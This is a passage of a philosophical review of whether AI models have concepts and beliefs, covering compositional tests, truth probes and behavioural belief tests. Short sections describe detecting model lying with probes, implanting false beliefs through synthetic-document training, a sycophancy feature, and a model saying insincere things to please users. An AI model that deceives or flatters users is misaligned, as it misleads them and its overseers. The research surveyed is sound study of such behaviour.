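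This distinction matters less for deciding whether a particular model has concepts. If a model can recombine what it represents, and inspection shows that it reuses the same parts to do so, then it meets Evans's requirement, even if networks trained in other ways would have ended up with a list.

### Bags of words

In early tests, vision-language models were poor at combining concepts. Tristan Thrush and colleagues built *Winoground* (2022) from 400 pairs of images whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". On the strictest measure, a model had to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. People did this for 85.5 per cent of the pairs and one version of CLIP for 8 per cent, while guessing would succeed for about 17 per cent. CLIP could do worse than guessing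 because a model fails any pair for which it prefers the same caption for both images.

A year later, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues described such models as treating captions like bags of words, or unordered lists (*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, 2023). CLIP had to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". It was right 59 per cent of the time about relations like this and 62 per cent about which property belonged to which object. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

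They traced the problem to training. A batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in word order, so CLIP can do very well by checking which things are mentioned. When they added captions with swapped words to the batches, accuracy on relations rose to 81 per cent. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues then showed, in *SugarCrepe* (2023), that models could do well on such tests without using the images, because the wrong caption is often absurd, such as one that says the grass is eating the horse.

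Darina Koishigarina and colleagues found in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings both contain information about which property belongs to which object, so CLIP does more than add up vectors for horse, grass and eating. This information is lost when CLIP compares an image with a text. The researchers restored much of it by applying a single linear transformation to the text embeddings. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain more information than CLIP can use for matching, as they did with the colour of the ink in the Stroop test.

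### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, looked inside image models for the kind of structure that Fodor thought concepts must have. They wrote four tests, modelled on the small checks programmers use to confirm that one part of a program works correctly, and applied them to five image encoders, including two from CLIP. The images belonged to 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

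The researchers first tested whether the system classified images by the right visual properties. It classified about 98 per cent of images correctly. They then made colour a misleading clue, for example by making 99 per cent of the daxes in training red. With the three pretrained encoders, the system was still about 75 per cent accurate when that clue no longer held, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

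In another test, the researchers checked whether an encoder represented a property in the same way in different combinations. For instance, they trained a probe to tell the three layouts apart in images of clean-edged ovals, then tried it on other shapes and edges. The probe was correct about 75 per cent of the time, and did better after training on more combinations. The researchers could also mostly remove one property from the representation while leaving the others in place.

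All five encoders failed the last test, which was about causes. After Lovering and Pavlick removed the information about layout, so that a probe could no longer detect it, the classifier should have been unable to tell apart classes that differ only in layout. It still told them apart far more often than chance, so it must have been relying on something other than what the probes had found. Perhaps the encoder represents a dax as a whole as well as its parts. Lovering and Pavlick also suggest that their method of removal may be at fault, since they removed only the most informative direction for each property. Removing more directions also damaged the information about other properties.

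A later analysis of the encoders' layers didn't settle the question. The parts became detectable in earlier layers than the whole, as one would expect if the network built the whole from them. But when a probe mistook an oval for a rectangle in an image, the classifier usually didn't make the corresponding mistake until the final layer.

These are good tests of whether a network reuses its parts, but they don't test binding. Each image has only one layout, one shape and one kind of edge, so there is nothing to mix up. A network that just added the vectors for "horizontal", "oval" and "clean" could pass all four, even if it couldn't distinguish a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere.

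### How language models bind

Researchers have partly worked out how language models bind concepts. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts about which person lived in which country. They found that the models used something like the tags described above. The activity on a name and the activity on its country contained matching vectors, separate from the content of the name or country. When they swapped these vectors between two people, the models answered as if the people had swapped countries.

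A model can also find the right item in more than one way. A positional strategy uses the answer's place in the list, such as second, while a symbolic strategy retrieves whatever occurred with the word in the question, wherever that was. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that training on images can move a model from the positional strategy to the symbolic one.

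Researchers trained a small language model on problems such as "There is a red circle and a green triangle. The circle goes with item A and the triangle with item B. Which item goes with red?" The training lists never had more than eight objects. The model became perfect at these but was right only 37.2 per cent of the time on longer lists. The researchers then trained it with pictures of the shapes instead of written descriptions, and later mixed some written ones back in. The training examples still never had more than eight objects, but the model's accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5 per cent.

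To find out which strategy the model was using, Buzeta and colleagues prepared pairs of prompts for which the two strategies would give different answers, and copied activity from one prompt into the other. In its final layer, the model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position. After training on pictures, it relied mostly on content. They argue that counting positions stops working because a picture has no first or second object.

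Part of the improvement comes from images taking up many tokens, which exposes the model to a wider range of positions. When the researchers imitated this by scattering meaningless tokens through the written lists, the text-only model reached 57.5 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the gain. But the model trained on pictures also improved with these tokens, to 83.6 per cent, so the pictures seem to contribute something beyond the wider range of positions.

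The same pattern appears in Qwen, a family of large open models. On written problems that required two steps, the third-generation models that accept images averaged 63.5 per cent and their text-only counterparts 48.2 per cent. In the second generation, the two were nearly equal (30.8 and 30.6 per cent). In each generation, the versions that accept images used the symbolic strategy more than the text-only versions did, though the difference was large only in the third. These models had a lot of additional training, so images may not explain the whole difference.

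Correct answers are weak evidence of recombination, as the small model shows. On lists of up to eight objects, the model that counted positions and the model that matched content would have looked equally competent. Only the model that matched content comes close to a general ability to combine any colour with any shape, and even it was wrong on 30 per cent of the longer lists.

### Does the challenge still stand?

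Networks recombine better if their training shows them words in varied company. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, trained networks to translate commands such as "squat twice and crawl opposite left" into sequences of actions. One of eight verbs never occurred in the first half of a command during training, and always did in the test. The researchers varied how evenly the eight verbs were distributed in the second half, which they measured as entropy:

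$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of commands whose second half has verb $v$. $H$ is 0 if that verb is always the same and 3 if all eight verbs are equally common. Three standard kinds of network did better as $H$ rose, and this wasn't because they saw more examples. So a network without any built-in grammar can learn to use a verb in a position where it has never seen that verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that, as they have always said, this ability then depends on what training data the network happens to get.

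Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni deliberately tried to provide the right training in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained a network on many tiny languages in which some invented words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. Each problem included a few translated examples and a new phrase to translate. People who attempted such problems with no special training got about 81 per cent right. The network did about as well, and Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

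Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic, using the original examples and 100 new phrases to translate. The network was right for 51 of the phrases however the researchers assigned words to colours, and never right for 25. It failed more than half the time on one phrase that differed by a single word from a phrase it could handle. Lake suggested to them that the order of the examples might be responsible, and shuffling them raised accuracy on this phrase from 46 to 64 per cent. But neither the order nor the colours should matter to a systematic thinker. With the original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when the phrase applied the operations to green for the first time, and 16 per cent when the colour was yellow.

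The network also couldn't go beyond the operations it had trained on. These produced two to eight discs, and the network failed to learn to repeat a disc nine times, or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without rules of length four, the networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had trained on lengths three and five.

This is convincing evidence that Lake and Baroni's network lacks the ability they claimed for it. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give the new problems to people, but it is hard to imagine someone who understands "three times" and "five times" failing to understand "four times". Their broader conclusion, that current networks with generic designs don't behave systematically, goes further than their experiments, which concern small networks trained on a single kind of puzzle. They note that GPT-4 got only 58 per cent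 of Lake and Baroni's original problems right, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

A model that gets some combinations wrong may have real gaps, so that it can handle one version of a problem but not a similar one, or it may make random errors. A model with an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each try would get ten tries in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time, even with no particular gap. Repeated tests of the same version can distinguish the two, because only a persistent failure would suggest that the model can't form the thought. The 25 phrases that Lake and Baroni's network never translated correctly look like persistent failures.

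### Do people meet the constraint?

People also get combinations wrong. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people coloured letters while another task occupied their attention. People often reported a letter in the colour of its neighbour, and some were sure they had seen it. Declan Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that vision-language models fail on scenes with many objects in much the same way as people who get only a quick glance. In Lovering and Pavlick's study, the most common answer among 150 people was right for only 63 per cent of the images, mostly because the fuzzy edges were hard to see.

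Nobody takes such errors to mean that people lack the concepts of red or of an oval. The usual explanation distinguishes competence, what a thinker can do in principle, from performance, which also depends on time, memory and attention. The same explanation should be available for models, but it has to fit the pattern of errors. Treisman and Schmidt's subjects did better when they could attend to the letters, which fits a limit on attention. A limit on memory or attention might also explain why a network struggles with long lists, but it can't explain why the network applies a rule to green more reliably than to yellow.

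Whether people satisfy the constraint even in principle depends on what counts as entertaining a thought. Most people can see that "the bridge is divisible by seven" is grammatical and can draw a conclusion or two from it, but few could say what would make it true. If entertaining a thought requires knowing that, people fall short of the unrestricted constraint, and it would be unreasonable to demand that a machine meet it. If recognising a well-formed sentence is enough, people meet the constraint easily, but so does any competent language model, and so do probably many programs that nobody would credit with concepts.

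## From concepts to beliefs

Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature would presumably respond to a news report that the bridge has closed, a denial of that report and a novel in which the bridge closes, because all three mention the bridge. So the feature's activity doesn't show what the model thinks about the bridge, or whether the model accepts what it has read. A belief needs a proposition, something that can be true or false, and the right attitude to it, since people can also hope, fear or imagine that the bridge is closed.

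A thinker that can recombine concepts can form many propositions, but this ability doesn't determine which of them it accepts. Anyone who can think that the bridge is open can also think that it isn't, and a believer has to accept one of these or suspend judgement.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify neural networks' attitudes to propositions, a project he calls propositional interpretability. The eventual goal is a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and supposes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

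The philosopher David Lewis set a similar task in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have nearly complete access to what happens inside a network. They still lack an agreed theory of which internal facts amount to which attitudes.

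Sparse autoencoders could already produce a log of active features, but it would mix concepts the model is using with features that reflect its tendencies. One of Claude's features, for example, is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking of it as flattery, so this feature may reflect a tendency rather than a concept the model is using. There are also far too many propositions for each to have its own feature, so a thought log would have to show how the active concepts combine into propositions.

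Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to work out what was on each square from the model's activations. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activations to replace a black disc with a white one, the model's moves suited the altered board. Chalmers takes this as some evidence that the model had attitudes to propositions such as "there is a black disc on E4".

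In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov objects that the network might store information about squares and colours separately, and the probe might combine them. The probe's success would then show that the network has enough information to determine whether the proposition is true, but not that the network represents the proposition. Altering the activations doesn't settle this either, because changing one of two separate but associated concepts could also change the move.

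Tsvetkov applies the same objection to the matching tags that language models use to track who lives where. A tag shared by "Bob" and "Peru" leaves two separate vectors, just as giving two files the same label doesn't merge them. Tsvetkov calls this associative binding and contrasts it with structural binding, which would combine the concepts into a single representation, for example by joining their vectors end to end.

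This requirement is too strong in one respect. The words of a written sentence are also separate, and they express a proposition because readers use them together in a systematic way. Swapping the tags changes a model's answers to match, so the tagged vectors do much of what a merged vector would do. But Tsvetkov also points out that nothing in the tagged vectors represents the relation between Bob and Peru. Bob might live in Peru, come from there or refuse to go there, and these are different propositions.

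Chalmers tries to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds by including "generalized" attitudes. In this sense, even a thermostat represents that a room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. This lets the research go ahead, but a log of such states wouldn't show that a system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

### Probes for truth

Several groups have studied attitudes more directly by looking for a difference between a network's activity on true sentences and on false ones. If a model internally marks some sentences as true, and the mark helps determine what the model writes, the mark is a candidate for belief.

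Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on a language model's activations for sentences labelled true or false (*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, 2023). The probe usually classified sentences correctly, even on topics absent from its training data.

Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do without the labels (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). Their probe gives a probability $p^{+}$ to a statement and $p^{-}$ to its opposite, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

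$$\mathcal{L} = \left(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right)^2 + \min\left(p^{+}, p^{-}\right)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The formula does not refer to truth, so Burns and colleagues were betting that truth is the most prominent property in the network that exactly one member of each pair has.

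Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they had trained the probe on other negated sentences. The probe had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

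Burns and colleagues' method was fragile too. Many properties belong to exactly one of a statement and its negation, such as being what most Westerners believe, or being true in some imaginary world. A probe that detected one of these properties would satisfy the formula as well as a probe that detected truth.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with a wider range of sentences and a simpler probe (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023). They subtracted the average activation vector for false sentences from the average for true ones, and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. They also moved activations along this direction, which made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than accurate classification, because it shows that something along the direction affects whether the models treat a sentence as true. However, the direction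 sometimes differed between sentences with and without "not", even when both were about the locations of cities.

### Four standards for belief

These difficulties led the same two philosophers to ask what makes an internal state count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards. A state can meet each standard to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat the state as a belief.

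Accuracy requires the supposed beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to get the answers right, because beliefs are meant to help explain why a system succeeds, and false ones would rarely do so. Donald Davidson similarly argued that someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to assume that the speaker is right about most obvious things, such as whether it is raining, or the interpretation can't begin. A model trained on systematically false text might have well-founded but false beliefs and so fail this test. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this drawback because it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true.

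Coherence requires the beliefs to fit together, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "the bridge is open" and 0.8 to "the bridge is not open", which add up to 1.7. Someone with these degrees of belief would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge is open, and 80 cents for one worth a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 70 cents either way. Burns and colleagues' formula gives this pair a training loss of $0.7^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.13$, compared with 0.01 for the coherent pair 0.9 and 0.1.

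A coherent set of beliefs must also extend to combinations of sentences and stay the same when those sentences are reworded. If a method finds that a model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should find the same belief when the sentence is reworded to say that the dog is to the left of the cup. People aren't perfectly coherent, so it would be unfair to demand that a model be. But if a slight rewording reverses the result, it is hard to say which belief to ascribe to the model.

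Uniformity requires that one method of reading beliefs work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include this standard to make the representation useful to researchers. A model might track truth with a different code for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. Poor uniformity is therefore stronger evidence against a single truth representation than against belief.

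The standard of use requires the model to act on the representation as one acts on a belief. In one of their imagined examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's experiment only partly meets this standard, because they asked the models to judge sentences but not to act on their answers. A general test is hard to design, since what a system does with a belief depends on its aims, and a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest adviser does.

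### How general are truth directions?

Later results show that the trouble with negation depends on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true sentence above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. From the fourth layer of 32, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, ranking the false sentence above the true one in nearly every pair.

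One natural explanation is that the early layers register whether a city and a country go together, so a probe there would score "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" equally highly. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both plain and negated sentences well, presumably because the model had processed the "not" by then. Levinstein and Herrmann were therefore right that a probe can track something other than truth, but the failure doesn't show that the model never distinguishes true negated sentences from false ones.

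The model matters as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, and tested this by comparing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes transferred well to simple logical variations of the training sentences, but less well to harder question sets.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalized less well when the task required counting. They used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on one-step sums also did badly on sums with two or three steps.

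We can't yet conclude that the models lack beliefs about such things. The researchers didn't check whether the models could answer the questions, and the four models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Few people have a belief about whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 until they work it out, and a model that hasn't worked it out may also have no belief for a probe to find.

One of their results is fairly good evidence for uniformity. A probe trained only on one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on sentences about which country a city is in. Sums and cities have so little in common that the model must have something like a shared representation of correctness, at least for easy cases. But when the researchers first asked the model whether a statement was correct, the direction for factual sentences became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The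 representation may therefore depend on whether the model is assessing a sentence or just reading it.

Poulis and colleagues also cite work by Stefan Schouten and colleagues (2025), in which adding a premise before a sentence could change a probe's output. Believers should change their minds when they learn something relevant, so this sensitivity need not be a sign of instability. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state isn't a belief unless the thinker can revise it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that language models can do this within a conversation even though their weights stay fixed. Whether a change in the probe's output counts for or against belief therefore depends on whether the premise was relevant.

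It is also unclear whether truth probes measure acceptance. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which studied models playing people from earlier periods, warns that such probes may respond to how coherent or likely a sentence is. The study also found a direction that separates what people of a period believed from what was false for them, and this direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. A model can apparently represent what its character would endorse separately from whatever a truth probe detects. We would expect this if playing a role differs from believing, but it doesn't show that the truth probe detects belief.

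### Implanted facts

If training gives a model its beliefs, researchers should be able to give it a false one and see how far the effects spread. In an early attempt, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed a few of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than a single sentence. But as Chalmers notes, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would surely think of it.

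Stewart Slocum and colleagues examined such cases more systematically in *Believe It or Not* (2025), using three measures of how deeply a model believed an implanted fact. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, including rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it, and whether the model kept to the fact when people challenged it or when it scrutinised its own answer. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the fact in the same way as things it had learned in ordinary training.

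Training the model on many artificial documents that treated the fact as true often implanted it deeply. Stating the fact in a prompt did not, and neither did directly editing the model's internal workings. The resulting beliefs, if that is what they were, behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge on all three measures. The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The model gave these up more easily under pressure, and probes could distinguish them from what it really knew.

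The exceptions arguably count in favour of belief, though they may seem to count against it. A filing cabinet will store any sentence, however absurd, whereas a person who reads a hundred articles claiming that water boils at 50 degrees will have trouble believing it, because it conflicts with so much else they believe. The pattern Slocum and colleagues found suggests that a model's accepted facts support or undermine one another, which is part of what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by coherence.

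The probe results need more caution, since nobody is sure what truth probes measure. But they compare implanted facts with genuine ones, and if a probe doesn't distinguish the two, it is reasonable to treat them alike, whatever the probe responds to. An implanted fact is then as good a candidate for belief as the model's knowledge that Paris is in France, though this doesn't show that either is a belief.

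### What makes a state a belief

Truth probes make the most sense under representationalism, the view that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role in the system. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske both held versions of this view. People also represent things they only imagine or suppose, so representationalists have to explain how belief differs.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but someone who falsely believes this is mistaken, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen. A state is a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness.

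They argue that nothing in a model trained only to predict text meets this condition. The model's internal states are supposed to help it predict the next token, and a state that does so succeeds whether or not it is true. This applies even if the model represents the world in detail. If a false but simpler picture predicted the text better, it would be the right one for the model to have.

Further training on people's ratings can make truth part of what a model's states are supposed to achieve, if the ratings reward truthfulness. Such training can also help the states refer to things in the world. Hofweber and colleagues think that giving a model a camera, or training it on text chosen for its accuracy, might also make truth part of the states' aim. They admit that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. On their view, most chatbots could have beliefs, but the base models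 they are built from probably don't.

If the argument relies only on the fact that truth is a means to another end, it also counts against human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people's ability to track the truth is itself a by-product of selection for reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues would have to explain why truth became the standard for human beliefs and not for the corresponding states in a text predictor. They could answer that people criticise each other's beliefs for being false, and that nobody criticises a text predictor's states this way. But then the standard would come from a social practice, which may already extend to chatbots, since users often correct them.

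Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to coherence. They distinguish a system that breaks the rules of rationality, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from one to which the rules don't apply, such as a toaster. The internet is full of contradictions, and a model that has learned to predict it well should reproduce some of them. If such a model were equally likely to write that a bridge is open or that it is closed, it might be doing what it should, but the same behavior would be irrational in a model trained to be truthful.

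To apply rules about degrees of belief, one also needs to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking the model whether a proposition $p$ is the case, and adding up the probabilities it gives to every answer that amounts to "yes" and to every answer that amounts to "no". The model's degree of belief is then

$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model assigns 60 per cent probability to forms of "yes", 20 per cent to forms of "no" and the rest to evasive answers, its degree of belief is 0.75. Millière and Buckner report an objection from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025), who see no sound way to infer confidence in a proposition from the probability of some words. The two can differ, for example, if a model is very likely to answer "yes" because its training made it agreeable.

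### Belief without looking inside

Interpretationists think that searching inside a network for beliefs is unnecessary. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders. People successfully ascribed beliefs to one another for thousands of years before anyone knew what neurons were, which gives the view some support.

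On this approach, beliefs and desires have to be ascribed together, because neither alone predicts what someone will do. A driver who wants to get to Sausalito but avoids the Golden Gate Bridge may believe that it is closed. If she wanted to photograph an empty bridge, she would go there because of the same belief. Robert Stalnaker accordingly defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly held that believing something is being disposed to act as if it were so.

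Stalnaker holds that the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds. This makes contents coarse-grained, so sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds have the same content. The view suits a system whose knowledge is spread across millions of weights, with no separate part for each concept.

Arithmetic is a problem for the view that the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds. True sums are true in every possible world, so "37 + 15 = 52" and "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" have the same content. A model that accepts one and rejects the other seems both to believe that content and not to believe it. Stalnaker replied that people who get a sum wrong don't know what the sentence expresses, and that one person can have several separate systems of belief that don't share everything. Both replies could also be made for language models. But they bring back some of the distinctions that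 sets of worlds leave out, and it may be simpler to say that the thinker has different concepts in the two cases.

Davidson thought that belief requires concepts. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he argued that nobody can believe that a gun is loaded without having many other beliefs, for example about what guns are. He also argued that a believer must have a language and the concept of belief itself, because believing something involves understanding that one could be wrong. These requirements apply to the whole thinker, so a system whose behaviour met them would not also need a unit that represents guns.

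The usual objection to ascribing beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a vast table of ready-made replies. The machine behaves as sensibly as a person, but hardly anyone wants to say that it believes what it says. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine because they produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's example still shows that how a system works internally can matter to whether it has beliefs. An interpretationist can accept this by denying beliefs to lookup tables while leaving open how else a believer might work.

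### A behavioural test

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on a version of interpretationism. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players work out who the werewolf is. In Werewolf, a model might have to estimate the chance that a player was the werewolf, decide whether to vote that player out, and accept or refuse a bet on whether that player was the werewolf.

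If the model has a degree of belief about the player, a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ rises with $z$ in a simple way:

$$\log\frac{P_j(\text{yes})}{1 - P_j(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case and let some decisions require more confidence than others. The researchers estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but they were much worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so one degree of belief per case seems to be enough.

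Some questions were equivalent but worded differently. For example, an instruction to act if the chance is above one in three should lead to the same choice as a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often acted only at higher confidence when the choice was described as a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this tendency. Their stated probabilities were also informative, and for the best models one such answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the others combined. This partly answers Keeling and Street, because Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of a belief rather than as the belief itself.

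It is less clear whether these beliefs belong to the model as a whole or to each conversation. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to follow. A model may therefore have a rough opinion about a case overall and form a more definite one in each conversation.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Every question in a case was about how likely one event was, and a model only had to answer, without facing any consequences. It would be stronger evidence of belief if the same number predicted what a model did over a long task when nobody had asked it about the event.

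### Acting on beliefs

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think there is already a strong case that ChatGPT has beliefs. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They argue that answering a question depends on having beliefs and intentions, so if ChatGPT really answers questions, it has both. They see no more reason to doubt that ChatGPT answers questions than to doubt that a person does.

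Cappelen and Dever's argument can be reversed. If answering presupposes beliefs, someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs has equal reason to doubt that it answers questions, as opposed to producing text that people can use as answers. We also say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot, unlike a calculator, responds to follow-up questions and objections. But then most of the support for their conclusion comes from the richness of the behaviour, not from the word "answer".

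Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They find good evidence that language models represent the world on most of the leading theories of representation, but they think it is an open question whether the models have stable dispositions to act. Interpretationists require such dispositions for belief because beliefs are supposed to explain actions. Representationalists require them too, because a representation that doesn't reliably guide behaviour can hardly play the role of a belief.

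The most favourable evidence Goldstein and Levinstein cite comes from coding agents, which divide a large job into parts, write a plan, run tests and change course when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file. They hesitate because the agent's goals come from its user, because each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and because its behaviour may come from a patchwork of influences rather than a unified set of aims.

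Some of these worries seem weaker than others. Models get goals from other people, but employees get many of theirs that way too. The amnesic patient H.M. formed few lasting memories after his operation but obviously still had beliefs, and a model likewise keeps what it learned in training. The patchwork of goals is a more serious worry. If a small change in wording leads a model to pursue something quite different, it may have no consistent set of desires that we could use to make sense of its beliefs.

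Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies on the models' behalf. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess needn't agree with one writing poetry. Or the model might have a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things to different people. Smolin and Wilder's results give the first reply some support, since a model's opinions varied with its reasoning but still had a good deal in common from one attempt to the next. On the second reply, the model's beliefs would be stable, but much of what it says would be insincere.

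### Does belief need concept units?

Fodor's version of representationalism comes closest to requiring cross-modal units. If thoughts are built from symbols as sentences are built from words, a system that believed the bridge was closed would need a symbol for the bridge, though that symbol could be a pattern across many neurons rather than a single feature.

Other forms of representationalism do not require such symbols. A map can show that Sausalito is north of the bridge by the positions of its marks, without a separate part that means "north of". If some beliefs are more like maps than sentences, a network could represent a fact without having a unit for every concept that people use to report it. The model trained on Othello may be an example, whether or not Tsvetkov is right that it represents no propositions.

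For interpretationists, a concept unit at most helps explain how a system behaves like a believer. They can accept that believing that the bridge is closed requires the concept of a bridge, but they will say that the system's behaviour shows whether it has that concept. So a failed search for a bridge unit would not rule out beliefs about the bridge, just as the missing San Francisco neuron did not show that CLIP couldn't recognise the city.

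## Knowledge and features for known names

People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or find out which animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information and don't know anything. The same may be true of a chatbot that gives the capital of France, even though it sounds natural to say that it knows the answer. The distinction matters because nearly all philosophers agree that whoever knows something also believes it. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, saying that language models know things therefore looks like a quick way to show that they have beliefs.

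Some language models contain features that respond differently to names the model has facts about and names it doesn't. These features, the closest thing researchers have found to a unit for knowing, affect whether the model answers or declines. Such a model can therefore detect that it lacks an answer, which a dictionary can't do.

### Telling known names from unknown ones

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and then in Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

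They then used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active on the last token of each name. If $f_j$ is the share of names that activate feature $j$, the feature's score for detecting known names is

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

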